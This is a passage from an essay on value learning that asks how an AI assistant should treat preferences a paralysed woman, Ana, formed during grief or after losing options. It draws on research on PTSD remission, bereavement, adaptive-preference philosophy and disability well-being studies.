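PTSD often goes away. *Remission from post-traumatic stress disorder in adults* (Morina et al., 2014) combined 42 long-term studies of people who mostly had no specific treatment, and found that on average 44% no longer had the disorder after a little over three years. Treatment can help. *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in Women* (Schnurr et al., 2007) randomly assigned 284 female veterans and soldiers either to prolonged exposure, in which patients gradually confront what they have been avoiding,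 or to a therapy focused on current problems. Afterwards, 41% of the exposure group no longer met the criteria for PTSD, compared with 28% of the other group. Both papers measured symptoms, not preferences. Choices driven by avoidance probably change when the avoidance ends, but remission rates don't show how often this happens or which other choices change with them.

Nothing in Ana's story shows that she had PTSD, but she was plainly distressed when her assistant recorded her preferences at three months. If she recovers, her refusal to look at the plans for the house is the recorded preference that the assistant should trust least. If she opens the plans a year later and starts changing the layout, she was probably avoiding them earlier because they upset her.

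Her choice of the clinic, by contrast, matches the message she sent her friend before the fall, when she was healthy and calm, so distress can't be the whole explanation. An assistant that deleted everything from the acute period would lose the only record of Ana confirming her earlier view after learning something about what paralysis is like. It would do better to keep the record, note her condition and her belief in a 40% chance of success, and ask her again later.

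### Grief that ends quickly

Research on bereavement suggests that grief often doesn't last long, although many people would expect it to and would put Ana's choice at three months down to it. *Resilience to Loss and Chronic Grief* (Bonanno et al., 2002) followed 205 older Americans whose husband or wife died during a long-running study, which had interviewed them before the death. About 46% had low levels of depression before the death and at both 6 and 18 months after it, a pattern Bonanno calls resilience. Only about 11% became depressed and then recovered, the course many people think of as normal. About 16% became depressed and stayed that way.

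The exact share of people who are resilient depends on the statistical assumptions. Infurna and Luthar (2016), in *Resilience to Major Life Stressors Is Not as Common as Thought*, found much less resilience when they relaxed some standard assumptions about how alike the people within each group are. These studies also measured depression and life satisfaction rather than preferences. A widow might feel much as she did before the death but want a completely different life, or she might grieve for years without changing what she wants.

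Moller (2007), in *Love and Death*, finds quick recovery troubling even though it spares people pain. Moller argues that a husband who is back to normal within a couple of months of losing a wife he loved no longer registers how much he has lost, and so has less insight into his own situation. If this is right, a calm later self isn't always the better judge. The friend who thinks Ana saw her loss clearly at three months is in effect applying Moller's argument to climbing.

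*Do Reasons Expire?* (Marušić 2018) raises a related puzzle. Marušić grieved for his mother because she had died, and within weeks he grieved much less, although she was still dead and her death mattered as much as ever. If her death was a good reason to grieve in the first week, why wasn't it an equally good reason later? People's need to get on with their lives can explain the change, but that need is a fact about the mourner, not about the person who died.

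*The Rationality of Emotional Change* (Na'aman, 2021) replies that an emotion is a process, and that what is fitting at one stage can depend on earlier stages. Having grieved can therefore make it fitting to grieve less, even though the loss is the same. *Grief and Recovery* (Preston-Roedder and Preston-Roedder, 2017) argues that someone who recovers quickly has not necessarily failed the person who died. It also seems possible to understand a loss without hurting. If Ana at 39 can describe exactly what climbing gave her and what she misses, it's hard to argue that she no longer understands what she lost.

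Moller's argument is a reason for the assistant to check whether Ana still understands what she lost, but not to book the clinic. Even if her grief at three months was her most accurate response to the injury, it was not evidence about whether the treatment worked.

### How much people change their answers anyway

People also change their answers when nothing has happened to them. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, they did so 6–20% of the time. In each session, participants compared 60 pairs of hypothetical patients, described by eight features such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Six of the pairs appeared twice. A switch within one session is unlikely to reflect a new moral outlook. Switching was more common in hard cases, where some features favoured one patient and some the other.

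Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session, to estimate how much weight they gave to each feature. The models from two sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (a correlation of −0.12). The researchers then divided the 404 participants at the median in two ways, by how steady their answers were and by how steady their models were. Three patterns emerged:

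- The 196 people with steadier answers relied increasingly on the features they cared about most.
- Another 55 people switched answers often, but their models stayed fairly constant. They weighed many features each time, so close cases could go either way.
- The remaining 153 were unsteady in both respects. The weight they gave to different features moved around a lot, and they answered faster than the group of 55, which may mean that they thought less about each case.

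These differences affected how well an AI system could learn from people. When Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on each person's own answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady in both respects than for those who were steady in both. Part of that gap follows from how the groups were defined, since people who often contradict themselves are hard to predict. A more informative result is that, for the unsteady group, a network trained on one session usually became less accurate on later answers. This suggests that their answers were partly drifting over time, not just varying at random.

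A two-week study of imaginary patients shows that a single reversal is weak evidence that anything has changed, but we can't use the study to estimate an error rate for Ana's decision about the clinic.

### Noise, temporary states and lasting change

A changed answer could be noise, and might reverse if the person were asked again the next day. It could come from a temporary state, such as acute grief, that pushes answers in one direction while it lasts. Or it could reflect a lasting change in preferences.

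Asking again soon is a good way to detect noise. Suppose that Ana prefers the career at three months but gives the wrong answer 15% of the time, independently each week. The chance that she would name the clinic four weeks running is 0.15⁴, or about 1 in 2,000, so if she did, the assistant could be fairly sure that noise wasn't the explanation. But she was grieving in all four weeks, so asking more times while she grieved wouldn't show whether her answer reflected grief or a settled preference.

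To do that, the assistant has to ask Ana the same question when she is in different states. It could ask after a good week as well as a bad one, and again after a year. The Afghan study suggests that it should also note what came just before the question, since she might answer differently after talking about the fall. Her answer probably depends on a temporary state if it keeps changing with her mood, but probably not if it stays the same in every mood for several years.

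Even then, the assistant couldn't be sure that the injury caused the change. Hanaoka and colleagues could compare men in badly shaken towns with men elsewhere who had aged just as much. The assistant has no such comparison for Ana, who might have lost interest in summits between 34 and 39 without the fall, as many climbers do. If the assistant had waited for her answers to settle, it would also have made the decision for her, because the clinic stopped accepting patients soon after she asked for a place.

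How long a preference lasts also doesn't show whether it deserves to be followed. The Japanese men were still more willing to take risks after five years, but we can't tell from this whether they had become braver or more reckless. If Ana's wish for the clinic had faded within six months, it could have been a symptom of grief that was best ignored or, as Moller might argue, a wish she formed while she still fully felt what she had lost.

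## When a preference formed under constraint deserves less trust

Ana's preferences at 39 may last, but people can also settle permanently into wanting very little. Philosophers have studied this mostly in cases of poverty and oppression, and many reserve the term "adaptive preference" for preferences they already distrust. We use the term neutrally here, so we still have to decide which adaptive preferences deserve less trust.

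Two of Ana's preferences may deserve less trust because in each case she lost interest in something after losing access to it. After the fall she could no longer climb, and at some point she stopped caring much about summits. At three months the clinic stopped taking patients, and at some point she stopped wanting its treatment.

Discounting these preferences wouldn't necessarily change what the assistant should do. At the 5% odds Ana now believes in, these tests affect whether the assistant should make the booking only if her earlier self valued walking more than 20 times as much as the life she could build with the money. Her message about spending everything she had might suggest that she did.

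### The fox and the grapes

In La Fontaine's fable, a starving fox can't reach some ripe grapes and declares them too green to eat. Elster, in *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter first published in 1983, uses the fable against utilitarian theories that judge an arrangement by how far it satisfies people's wants. The fox's opinion can hardly justify keeping him away from the grapes, since he thinks they are sour only because he expects never to get them. Yet under these theories, keeping him away seems to be no loss to him, because he doesn't want them.

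Elster objects to how the preference formed. The fox's wants shifted to fit his options without his noticing. If he had accepted that the grapes were out of reach and deliberately cultivated a taste for fruit lower down, Elster would call this character planning and would not object.

To apply this test, the assistant needs to know how Ana's preferences formed and whether she was aware of the process. Suppose that in her first winter after the fall she wrote to a friend that she had to find something in the mountains she could still be good at, and then signed up for a map-drawing class. Her love of maps would count as character planning. Her loss of interest in summits is harder to defend, because she never decided to give them up and only stopped mentioning them.

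The test seems too strict, though. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum points out that adults give up childhood dreams of becoming opera singers or basketball stars, often without noticing, and nobody distrusts their later career choices. In *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, Begon accepts this objection and turns to Ben Colburn's refinement, which treats a preference as suspect if its cause *has to* stay hidden, because the person couldn't keep the preference for that reason once she knew about it.

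Begon gives the example of a woman who gave up science because a sexist teacher subtly undermined her. The woman doesn't share the teacher's view of women, so if she learned the cause, she would either find another reason for her choice or reconsider it. If she learned instead that she had given up because she lacked the talent, she wouldn't need to doubt her new path.

Suppose Ana says the clinic's doctors are charlatans, and the assistant finds that she first said so the week the clinic stopped taking patients. If she points to the published results, she has a reason for her refusal that she can stand by, whatever first prompted it. If she has nothing to add, Colburn's test gives the assistant grounds to doubt her preference.

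Colburn's version still accepts some troubling cases. If the teacher had persuaded the woman more thoroughly, she would agree that science isn't for women and thank him for his advice. Tests of process also miss people who adapt knowingly. The economist Amartya Sen writes of beggars and dominated housewives who suppress their suffering to keep going. Begon observes that many such people seem well aware of what they are doing, so they aren't fooling themselves as the fox is.

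### Deprivation and the list of capabilities

Sen looks at the person's situation instead. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (Begon, 2015) retells his best-known example, a 1944 health survey in India after the Great Bengal Famine. Only 2.5% of widows described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5% of widowers. The widows had more malnutrition and related illness, but a government that sent doctors wherever people complained most would have sent them to the widowers.

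These answers don't prove that the widows wanted less food. They may have been judging their health by a lower standard, which would be recalibration. Either explanation makes contentment a poor basis for sharing out healthcare, so the difference doesn't matter for Sen's purpose. Sen proposes looking instead at people's capabilities, their real opportunities to do and be things. For Ana, the assistant would check whether she can get into buildings, see a doctor and earn a living, and wouldn't take her 8 out of 10 as proof that she lacks nothing.

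Nussbaum judges preferences by their content. She lists central capabilities, including bodily health, bodily integrity, practical reason and emotional attachments. In her view, a preference learned through habit counts if it is for something on the list, but not if it is for doing without it.

Nussbaum supports this with the example of videos that an organisation of self-employed women made to show other women their options. She thinks we approve of the results because the videos encouraged self-respect and economic independence. If they had taught women to hide at home and accept beatings, we wouldn't say that the women's preferences had improved. A defender of process tests could reply that videos teaching this would be propaganda, not information. But it's hard to explain why without some view of what the women are worth and how others should treat them, which is Nussbaum's point.

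What the list implies about Ana depends on its wording. Her contentment without walking is suspect if the list includes walking, but if it includes mobility instead, her wheelchair gives her that wherever there is a ramp or a lift. Begon favours the more abstract wording. The list also doesn't clearly settle the question of the clinic, because the treatment could improve or damage her bodily health.

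Elizabeth Barnes objects that Nussbaum's list makes disabled people's satisfaction with their lives suspect by definition. Begon adds that Nussbaum's method may be circular. The list is supposed to reflect agreement among people whose preferences are reliable, but a preference counts as reliable only if it favours the items on the list.

Begon therefore proposes that people need to have had a central capability, though not to value it, before we trust their rejection of it. If women who have never had economic independence see no use for it, that isn't a reason to drop it from the list. Begon words the condition for distrust in two ways, which can give different answers for someone injured as an adult. In one version the person has never experienced the opportunity, and in the other she lacked it when she formed the preference. Suppose Ana spent the first months after her injury without a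 suitable wheelchair and decided then that getting about wasn't important. She had experienced mobility for 34 years but lacked it when she made up her mind, so only the second version gives a reason to distrust her preference.

### Preferences that would change under better conditions

Serene Khader, who writes about women in poor countries, identifies adaptive preferences by both their content and the circumstances in which they form. As Begon quotes her, these preferences are "incompatible with an agent's basic wellbeing" and formed under unjust conditions. They also keep the person deprived and would disappear if the person had better conditions or better information.

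This definition excludes harmless preferences, such as an oppressed woman's preference for pineapple over mango. It also excludes preferences that injustice didn't cause, even if they can be life-threatening, such as the choice of someone with plenty of good options to take up a dangerous sport. Khader's test therefore gives us no reason to discount Ana's love of climbing at 33, even though climbing paralysed her.

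Ana's wish at 39 to start a map business also passes, since running one is compatible with basic flourishing. Her refusal of the clinic probably passes too. A 5% chance of success makes it hard to argue that refusing perpetuates her deprivation, and a fall is a misfortune, not an injustice. The test is more useful for smaller preferences. Suppose her climbing club, her main source of company, has met upstairs since before her accident, and she now says she never liked the meetings. If the club moves to the ground floor and she starts going every week, the stairs probably caused her dislike.

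To use the test, the assistant needs a minimal standard of flourishing and a prediction of what Ana would want under better conditions. Even if it correctly predicts that Ana would lose interest in drawing maps if she could climb again, this wouldn't show that she is wrong to love drawing them in the life she has. People adapt to better conditions too, so a change of mind shows only that the old preference depended on the old conditions.

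The injustice requirement also fits Ana's situation badly. If a person stops seeing friends because an accident has left her hopeless, her preference for isolation may harm her as much as if discrimination had caused it. Khader designed the test for development work, where injustice is usually the main concern, so a system that handles accidents and bereavements would have to drop or loosen this requirement.

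### Preferences that survive reflection

Donald Bruckner defends adaptive preferences. He starts from the idea that our ordinary preferences give us reasons to act, although other reasons can outweigh them. Those preferences all depend partly on our past choices and on what has been available to us. People tend to like the food they grew up with and the careers they were able to enter, and this doesn't make them irrational. Bruckner concludes that we should presume an adaptive preference to be rational, and he uses the person's own appraisal to distinguish good ones from bad ones.

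The assistant would need Ana's considered opinion of her own preference. If she thinks about what she has given up and is still content with that preference, it gets full weight under Bruckner's test. If she wishes she still cared about summits and sees her indifference as a kind of numbness, the presumption in the preference's favour no longer holds.

Bruckner also separates changes of taste from false beliefs. In the usual telling, the fox is mistaken about the grapes. If Ana refused the clinic because she wrongly thought a patient had died there, the assistant should correct the mistake before asking what she wants.

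The weak point of Bruckner's test is how much reflection to require. Bruckner acknowledges that people can reflect and still endorse something irrational, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, but requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding. He also resists the view that a person is wasting her life if she has lowered her aims so far that nothing can disappoint her and is pleased with the result. She can pass his test, and so could the woman who now agrees with her sexist teacher.

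### Poor guides to well-being and poor guides to entitlement

Some of the disagreement between these philosophers goes away if they are asking about different things. Begon calls a preference *well-being adaptive* if it is a poor guide to the person's own interests, usually because they formed it irrationally. A preference is *justice adaptive* if it is a poor guide to what people are owed, and a preference can be adaptive in one sense but not the other.

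The fox would be better off if he wanted the grapes and could reach them, but nobody owes him grapes, so his preference is only well-being adaptive. A widow who gives her food to her children may be acting in her own interests, either because she cares more about them than about herself or because she will later need them to look after her. Her preference is rational, but it gives nobody a reason to give her healthcare lower priority than a widower's, so it is only justice adaptive. A kidnap victim's attachment to the kidnapper is both well-being adaptive and justice adaptive.

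Suppose a mapping agency's office is up a flight of steps, so Ana, a disabled mapmaker, stops applying for office jobs and works from home. While the steps remain, working from home is probably best for her, and an assistant looking for work on her behalf should follow that choice. But if the agency asks whether disabled mapmakers need access to its office, her choice isn't evidence that they don't. She might say that she would have taken a job there if the office had a lift. Begon treats this kind of case separately, because the person's choice has adapted but her underlying preference hasn't. The remedy is to provide the missing option and consult her about it.

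Now suppose Ana has decided that summits are for show-offs, but would drop this opinion if she realised that it began when she could no longer reach them. A trip to one in an adapted vehicle with old friends would delight her. Her opinion is therefore a poor guide to her well-being, but it bears on justice only if someone owes her access to a summit.

Both preferences would appear in the same log, but an assistant helping Ana plan her week should trust the first more than the second. A system that pools many people's logs to advise a government on access to workplaces should do nearly the opposite, because the first preference would mislead it and the second is irrelevant.

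Begon notes that the distinction can't be drawn in theories that base a person's entitlements directly on her interests. Rosa Terlazzo adds that the same adapted preference can look better or worse for someone depending on whether we judge it from before or after the change.

Begon's distinction helps with the worry that calling someone's preferences adaptive is insulting. Khader objects that process tests treat people with adaptive preferences as less reflective than everyone else. Begon replies that almost everyone has some well-being adaptive preferences, and that a preference can be justice adaptive even when the person has reasoned well and only her options are at fault.

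### Whether adaptation explains anything

Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are troubling, some fault other than being adaptive must explain why. The tests described so far seem to support this. Nussbaum objects to what the person wants, Khader partly to the injustice in the person's circumstances, and Colburn to the loss of autonomy, the ability to decide for oneself. Each also accepts that many adaptations are harmless.

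Suppose Ana and another patient both refuse the clinic because they falsely believe its treatment kills one patient in three. Ana came to believe this after the clinic stopped taking patients, while the other patient read it in a newspaper. Both need the correct figure, and both may change their minds when they get it. The assistant should therefore do the same for both, even though Ana's belief began as sour grapes.

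Eftekhari (2020), in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, agrees that only some adaptive preferences are problematic but replies that those share an error in reasoning. When we choose between options, we compare them on particular criteria and then form an overall judgement. An option's unavailability can properly affect the overall judgement, since there is often little point in pursuing what we can't have. But it gives us no reason to change what the criteria mean or how much they matter.

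Eftekhari's example is a car buyer who ranks fuel efficiency above an elegant interior because of a long commute. If the efficient car becomes unavailable, the buyer can sensibly settle for the elegant one. But the buyer would be wrong to decide that efficiency matters less than elegance, because the commute is still just as long.

Suppose Ana used to judge a day in the mountains mainly by how physically challenging it was. She makes no error if she now says, "I can't climb, so maps are the best way to spend my days." But if she says that drawing maps was always the real physical challenge, she has changed what "physical challenge" means so that her remaining option ranks first.

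The test is harder to apply when Ana says that physical challenge matters less to her now. For the car buyer, the only relevant change is which cars are for sale. Ana's injury changed her options, but it also changed her body, her pain, her work and her friendships, and any of those other changes could be a good reason to care about different things. The error would be clear only if she had come to care less about challenge for no reason except that she could no longer climb.

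The reply doesn't fully defeat Dorsey's argument. If an advertisement had persuaded the car buyer that efficiency didn't matter, the reasoning would be just as bad, so the underlying fault seems to be revising one's criteria without a relevant reason. Still, Eftekhari identifies a way that losing an option can cause this fault, which gives an assistant something to look for after a loss. Dorsey's argument does rule out automatically discounting every preference Ana formed after the fall.

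### What a machine could check

The tests need different evidence, and several of them also need a view about what makes a life go well.

| Test | Evidence needed | View of the good life needed |
|---|---|---|
| Elster: did the change happen without her noticing? | A dated record of how the preference formed | None |
| Colburn: could it survive her learning the cause? | Her reaction to the suspected cause | None |
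| Sen: is she content despite serious deprivation? | Her actual condition, apart from her ratings | Which opportunities matter |
| Nussbaum: does she want to go without a central capability? | What the preference is for | A full list of central capabilities |
| Begon: has she had the capability she rejects? | Her past and present opportunities | A list, which people with experience of the items can revise |
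| Khader: is it harmful, and would it fade under better conditions? | What she wants when conditions improve | A minimal standard of flourishing and of justice |
| Bruckner: does she endorse it on reflection? | Her considered opinion | None |
| Eftekhari: did losing the option change her criteria? | Her criteria before and after | None |

Nussbaum's test would be the easiest to program because it needs no history, but whoever wrote the list would make most of the decision. The tests with "None" in the last column still need a standard of good reasoning or adequate reflection. Armstrong and Mindermann found that a system can't learn such normative assumptions from behaviour alone.

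Ana's assistant has an unusually good record of her history. It knows when the clinic stopped taking patients and can search her messages for when she lost interest. If she first dismissed the treatment at four months and the disappointing results came out in her third year, the results can't have caused her change of mind, though they may be why she refuses now. Begon holds that a preference with a suspect origin stops being well-being adaptive once the person can give independent reasons for it. On this view, the assistant can use the history to decide what to ask Ana, but the history doesn't settle whether to trust her answer.

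An assistant that can hold a conversation can easily ask Ana for her *reasons*. It could mention that her view of the clinic changed soon after the clinic stopped taking patients and ask what she makes of that. It would also need to correct any wrong figures and avoid suggesting an answer. But people, like the fox, are good at finding reasons for what they already want. Begon describes someone who learns in therapy that stigma shaped a preference, pushes this to the back of their mind and keeps insisting they never wanted to go to university. A fluent explanation from Ana is therefore weaker evidence than one that matches what she said and did before the assistant asked.

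*Restoring an option* gives evidence that doesn't depend on Ana's explanations. Suppose a climbing centre installs equipment that lets her climb using her arms. Suppose also that she has a 50% chance of taking it up within a few months if she lost interest only because climbing was closed to her, and a 5% chance if she has really lost interest. Taking it up then multiplies the odds of the first explanation by 10, while staying away only about halves them. She might stay away because her old partners have moved on, or because pulling herself up a rope isn't the kind of climbing she loved.

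This check works best for things that are easy to restore and easy to give up again, such as a ramp, a lift or a trial session. The clinic has already done part of it by offering Ana a place. Unlike the fox, she is inclined to refuse something she can have, which counts against the idea that she rejects the treatment only because she can't have it. But the offer only restores access to a treatment that she thinks has a 5% chance of working, and nobody can give her the ability to walk for a month to see whether she still wants it.

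## What disabled people report about their lives

Ana's rating of her life fell from 8 to 3 after the injury and was back at 8 five years later. Psychologists call this return towards an earlier level of happiness "hedonic adaptation". If it is common after a serious injury, her assistant has less reason to suspect that the later 8 comes from poor judgement, and it could have told her at three months that she would probably feel better in time.

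### Two famous studies

Many people cite Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978), *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims*, as proof that paralysed people become as happy as anyone else. The psychologist Dan Gilbert told an audience that lottery winners and paraplegics are equally happy after a year, but admitted ten years later that he had misstated the facts (quoted in Collins, *How happy is a paraplegic a year after losing the use of their legs?*).

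Brickman and colleagues questioned 29 people who had been paralysed in accidents within the past year, 22 lottery winners, and 22 people from the same area with neither experience. On a scale from 0 to 5, the paralysed group rated their present happiness at 2.96 on average, and the comparison group rated theirs at 3.82. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) point out in *Does Happiness Adapt?* that this difference was statistically significant. The paralysed group still averaged above the middle of the scale, which many people would not have expected. But Brickman and colleagues had no ratings from before the accidents, so they couldn't measure how far anyone had recovered.

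Many people with serious disabilities report a good quality of life when outsiders expect a poor one. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) named this the disability paradox. They interviewed 153 people with a range of disabilities, and 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities reported a good or excellent quality of life, as Mavaddat, Sadler and colleagues (2021) recount in *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?*

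In the British survey that Oswald and Powdthavee used, people who were not disabled rated their satisfaction with life at 5.28 out of 7 on average. Among people too disabled to work, the average was 4.69 for those who could still manage everyday activities such as climbing stairs and 4.05 for those who couldn't. Disabled people can be less satisfied on average than people who are not disabled and still be much more satisfied than outsiders expect. These figures don't show whether a disability is bad in itself.

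A "good" rating can also come from hope. Mavaddat and colleagues interviewed 28 British stroke survivors four to six months after their strokes. Seven had little disability but called their health fair or poor, and they often mentioned pain, tiredness and worry about the future. Eight had a significant disability but called their health good or excellent. They talked about their progress, and one man felt he was "winning over the stroke". We can't tell from his answer how he would rate his health if he knew his disability was permanent. If Ana had given her life a 7 at three months because she was sure the clinic would cure her, the rating wouldn't have meant that she had come to terms with using a wheelchair.

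### Following people through the change

A cross-sectional survey collects answers from each person once. If people disabled for ten years are happier than those disabled for one, they may have adapted, or the unhappiest may have died or stopped answering surveys. Panel studies collect answers from the same people year after year, so researchers can compare what a person reported before and after becoming disabled.

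Oswald and Powdthavee found 61 people in the British panel who had become disabled and had answered the survey for at least five years in a row. Their average satisfaction was about 4.8 in each of the two years before the disability began, 3.7 in the year it began, and 4.1 two years later. For the very few who became disabled through an accident, as Ana did, satisfaction fell by nearly 2 points, and after two years they had regained slightly more than half of that.

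The psychologist Richard Lucas (2007) analysed the same British and German surveys and concluded that people hardly adapt to disability at all. Statistical method seems to explain much of the disagreement. Oswald and Powdthavee estimated the effect of disability on life satisfaction in two ways, with these results in points on the seven-point scale:

| Method | Moderate disability, at first | Moderate, after three years | Severe disability, at first | Severe, after three years |
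|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random effects | −0.63 | −0.77 | −0.96 | −1.06 |
| Fixed effects | −0.41 | −0.20 | −0.60 | −0.41 |

In a fixed-effects model, which compares each person only with herself in other years, people recovered about half of the loss in reported well-being from a moderate disability and about a third of the loss from a severe one. In a random-effects model, which also compares different people with each other, neither group recovered any of it.

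The British panel included 129 people who were disabled in every year, with an average satisfaction of about 4.3. In a random-effects model, their low scores count as evidence that long disability keeps people unhappy. They have little effect on a fixed-effects estimate, because the panel has no data from before they became disabled. They may have been unhappy before then, which would make the random-effects estimate too pessimistic. Oswald and Powdthavee think this difference in method explains why Lucas found so little adaptation, but they aren't certain. The fixed-effects comparison is more relevant to the assistant, which has to predict how one person's rating will change.

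Even the fixed-effects estimates vary with the sample. When Oswald and Powdthavee included only people who answered every year, their estimate of adaptation to severe disability rose to more than 60%, and they could not rule out complete adaptation to moderate disability. *Onset of disability and life satisfaction* (Pagán-Rodríguez, 2011) also used a fixed-effects model and found that working-age German men eventually returned to their earlier satisfaction.

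Studies also differ in whom they count as disabled. Oswald and Powdthavee counted only people too disabled to work, which would exclude Ana, who draws maps for a living. Ta (2019), in *Adaptation To Disability*, used a newer British panel and counted anyone who reported a long-standing illness, impairment or disability. This broader definition gave nearly ten times as many yearly reports of disability as the question about work would have.

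Ta found that people regained 20–80% of their lost satisfaction after three years or more. But this analysis included only people whose satisfaction had dropped when the disability began, which probably exaggerates the recovery. Suppose someone usually rates her satisfaction 5 but gives a 4 after a bad week in the year she becomes disabled. She enters the sample because of the bad week, and when she answers 5 again the next year, she seems to have adapted.

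Studies can also overestimate adaptation by including people whose disability went away. *Temporary Setback or Lasting Challenge?* (Kohler and Vanhoutte, 2025) followed more than 3,500 older Europeans who had begun having trouble with everyday tasks such as dressing. People whose difficulty was short-lived returned on average to their earlier level of well-being, while those whose difficulty lasted adapted much less. Lucas had included only people who stayed disabled for at least three years, which may be another reason he found so little recovery.

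The largest recent study of this kind, *Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability* (Stockel, 2023), followed 9,543 people in Britain who developed a long-standing illness or disability. Their life satisfaction and their ratings of their own health both fell sharply at first, but the falls later shrank, more so for life satisfaction. *Chronic disease onset and wellbeing development*, which uses German data, likewise reports that satisfaction with life fell about half as far as satisfaction with health when a chronic disease began.

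Partial recovery seems the safest prediction for someone newly disabled. Ana's full return to 8 is better than most of these studies would lead us to expect, so the assistant has some reason to ask what explains it.

### Who recovers

Powdthavee (2008), in *What Happens to People After Moderate and Serious Disability?*, also used the British panel to study satisfaction with seven areas of life. People with moderate disabilities adapted completely in these areas, while people with severe disabilities adapted little in any area that the disability had affected. Severe disability reduced satisfaction with health the most, followed by income and social life. Ana can work and get around her flat, so by the standards of these surveys her disability might count as moderate, although a doctor would call it severe.

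The evidence on age is harder to use. Ta divided people into three groups by their age when the disability began, and only the youngest group adapted, though only partly. *Age at disability onset and self-reported health status* (Jamoom, Horner-Johnson and colleagues, 2008) analysed a telephone survey of 11,905 disabled American adults. Compared with people disabled by the age of 21, those disabled between 22 and 44 had about 1.5 times the odds of calling their health fair or poor, after adjustment for current age and other differences. People may adapt better when they are young, or the illnesses that disable people later in life, such as arthritis, may simply be worse for their health than a disability from birth. Respondents were also rating their health, and someone can be satisfied with her life while rating her health as poor.

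Personality may help the assistant more, since it knew Ana for ten years before the fall. *Personality prior to disability determines adaptation* (2011) reports that, among 307 people who became disabled, moderately agreeable people were 0.32 standard deviations more satisfied after four years than moderately disagreeable ones. *Testing the Buffering Effect of Social Relationships in a Prospective Study* (Lucas and Chopik, 2021) found that people in an Australian panel who had more social support before a disability lost just as much satisfaction as people who had less. People with more support afterwards lost less satisfaction, but this may be partly because cheerful people find it easier to keep their friends.

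### Locked-in syndrome

The most extreme test of the disability paradox concerns people with locked-in syndrome, who are fully conscious but almost completely paralysed and unable to speak. Many communicate by blinking or moving their eyes. Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011), in *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association. Of these, 91 replied and 65 answered enough questions to be included. They had been locked in for a median of eight years, and about half had regained some speech.

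Bruno and colleagues asked each person to rate their life from −5, the worst period they had ever had, to +5, the best period before the illness. They chose this over an ordinary scale, on which a patient might answer "good, considering". They counted anyone at 0 or above as happy. By this measure, 47 people (72%) were happy, with a median of +3, and 18 (28%) were unhappy, with a median of −4.

The 72% is probably too high. People in more pain were more likely to skip the quality-of-life questions, and those who never replied may have been worse off still. Most respondents also needed a carer's help to answer, which could have discouraged complaints. The share of the 168 who were happy could be anywhere from 28%, if everyone missing from the analysis was unhappy, to 89%, if they were all happy. Even 28% would surprise someone who assumes that no one in this condition could be happy.

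People who had lived with locked-in syndrome for longer were more often happy. They may have adapted, but Bruno and colleagues note that unhappy patients may also have died sooner. The researchers still advise doctors to tell newly affected patients that they have a considerable chance of a happy life. If a patient asks to die, they advise doctors to propose waiting before acting on the request, because well-being can take up to a year to settle.

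The answers about resuscitation matter most for value learning. Only about half of the happy respondents, and 14% of the unhappy ones, wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped. Yet only 4 of the 59 people who answered a question about euthanasia said they wanted it. A system would be wrong about half the time if it assumed that patients who said they were happy wanted resuscitation, and it would usually be wrong if it assumed that patients who refused resuscitation wanted to die soon.

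### Why outsiders and disabled people disagree

Disabled people may be happier than outsiders imagine, or they may describe the same feelings in more cheerful terms than other people would. Researchers can investigate this by asking people how they feel at that moment instead of asking them to judge their lives overall. Riis and colleagues (2005) gave 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people a handheld device that asked about their mood repeatedly over a week. They found little evidence that the patients were less happy, although healthy people expected that they would be much less happy on dialysis.

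This method measures only part of well-being. Graham and Naci (2021), in *Well-Being After Severe Brain Injury*, distinguish experienced well-being, which is how good or bad someone feels at a given moment, from evaluated well-being, which is how she judges her life looking back. Ana could enjoy most of her days at 39 and still judge that the fall had made her life worse. Those answers would be consistent, and the assistant would be wrong to substitute one for the other.

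#### Scale use

Response shift could account for some of the recovery in the panel studies. Oswald and Powdthavee's fixed-effects estimates imply that people regained about 0.2 points in three years, or roughly 0.15 standard deviations. Sawatzky and colleagues found typical recalibration effects of 0.2–0.3 standard deviations. Recalibration of that size toward higher ratings could produce the whole average recovery without anyone feeling better.

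Oswald and Powdthavee reply that people who have been disabled for a long time still report lower satisfaction, which would be odd if they had completely rescaled their answers. They may still have partly rescaled them. Oswald and Powdthavee also saw a recovery on the General Health Questionnaire, a measure of distress that covers specific problems such as losing sleep. But respondents compare themselves with how they usually are, so someone who has slept badly for three years may report no change.

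*Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* raises a similar doubt about adaptation in general. It compares people's ratings on a scale with plots of how their satisfaction had changed over ten years. Of 1,127 people whose plots moved up and down by more than one point in total, only 147 had plots that might show a shock followed by a return to their earlier level. Most of these shocks were small, though, so the result may not apply to paralysis.

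Patients rate their lives much higher than healthy people imagine. Heather Lacey, Peter Ubel and others have investigated whether this is because patients use the rating scale differently, which is called recalibration. Graham (2021) reviews this research in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* and reports that recalibration can't be the main reason for the gap. People do, however, rate their health relative to others of their own age, and they answer differently when they know that researchers are surveying them as patients.

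#### Misprediction

Healthy people also seem to be bad at predicting what life with a disability would be like. They think about what would change and neglect what would stay the same, which psychologists call the focusing illusion. When Ana wrote to her friend before the fall, she was probably imagining never climbing again, not the breakfasts, films and conversations that would be much as before. Graham adds that healthy people underestimate how much they would adapt by learning new ways to do things and finding new goals.

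Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson (2005), in *Disability and Sunshine*, tried to correct both errors. Healthy people gave higher estimates of quality of life with paraplegia when asked to think about how their feelings about past upsets had changed over time, but not when asked to think about a wide range of things in their lives. This suggests that neglecting adaptation is the more important error, or at least the easier one to correct.

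Such an error could have changed Ana's decision at three months even if her tastes never changed. In the earlier example, she put the value of the life she could build at 1, walking again at 4 and a failed treatment at 0, so her belief in a 40% chance of success made the clinic worth trying. If the life she could build would really have been worth 2 to her, the clinic would have been worth trying only with a chance of success above 50%, and she should have declined.

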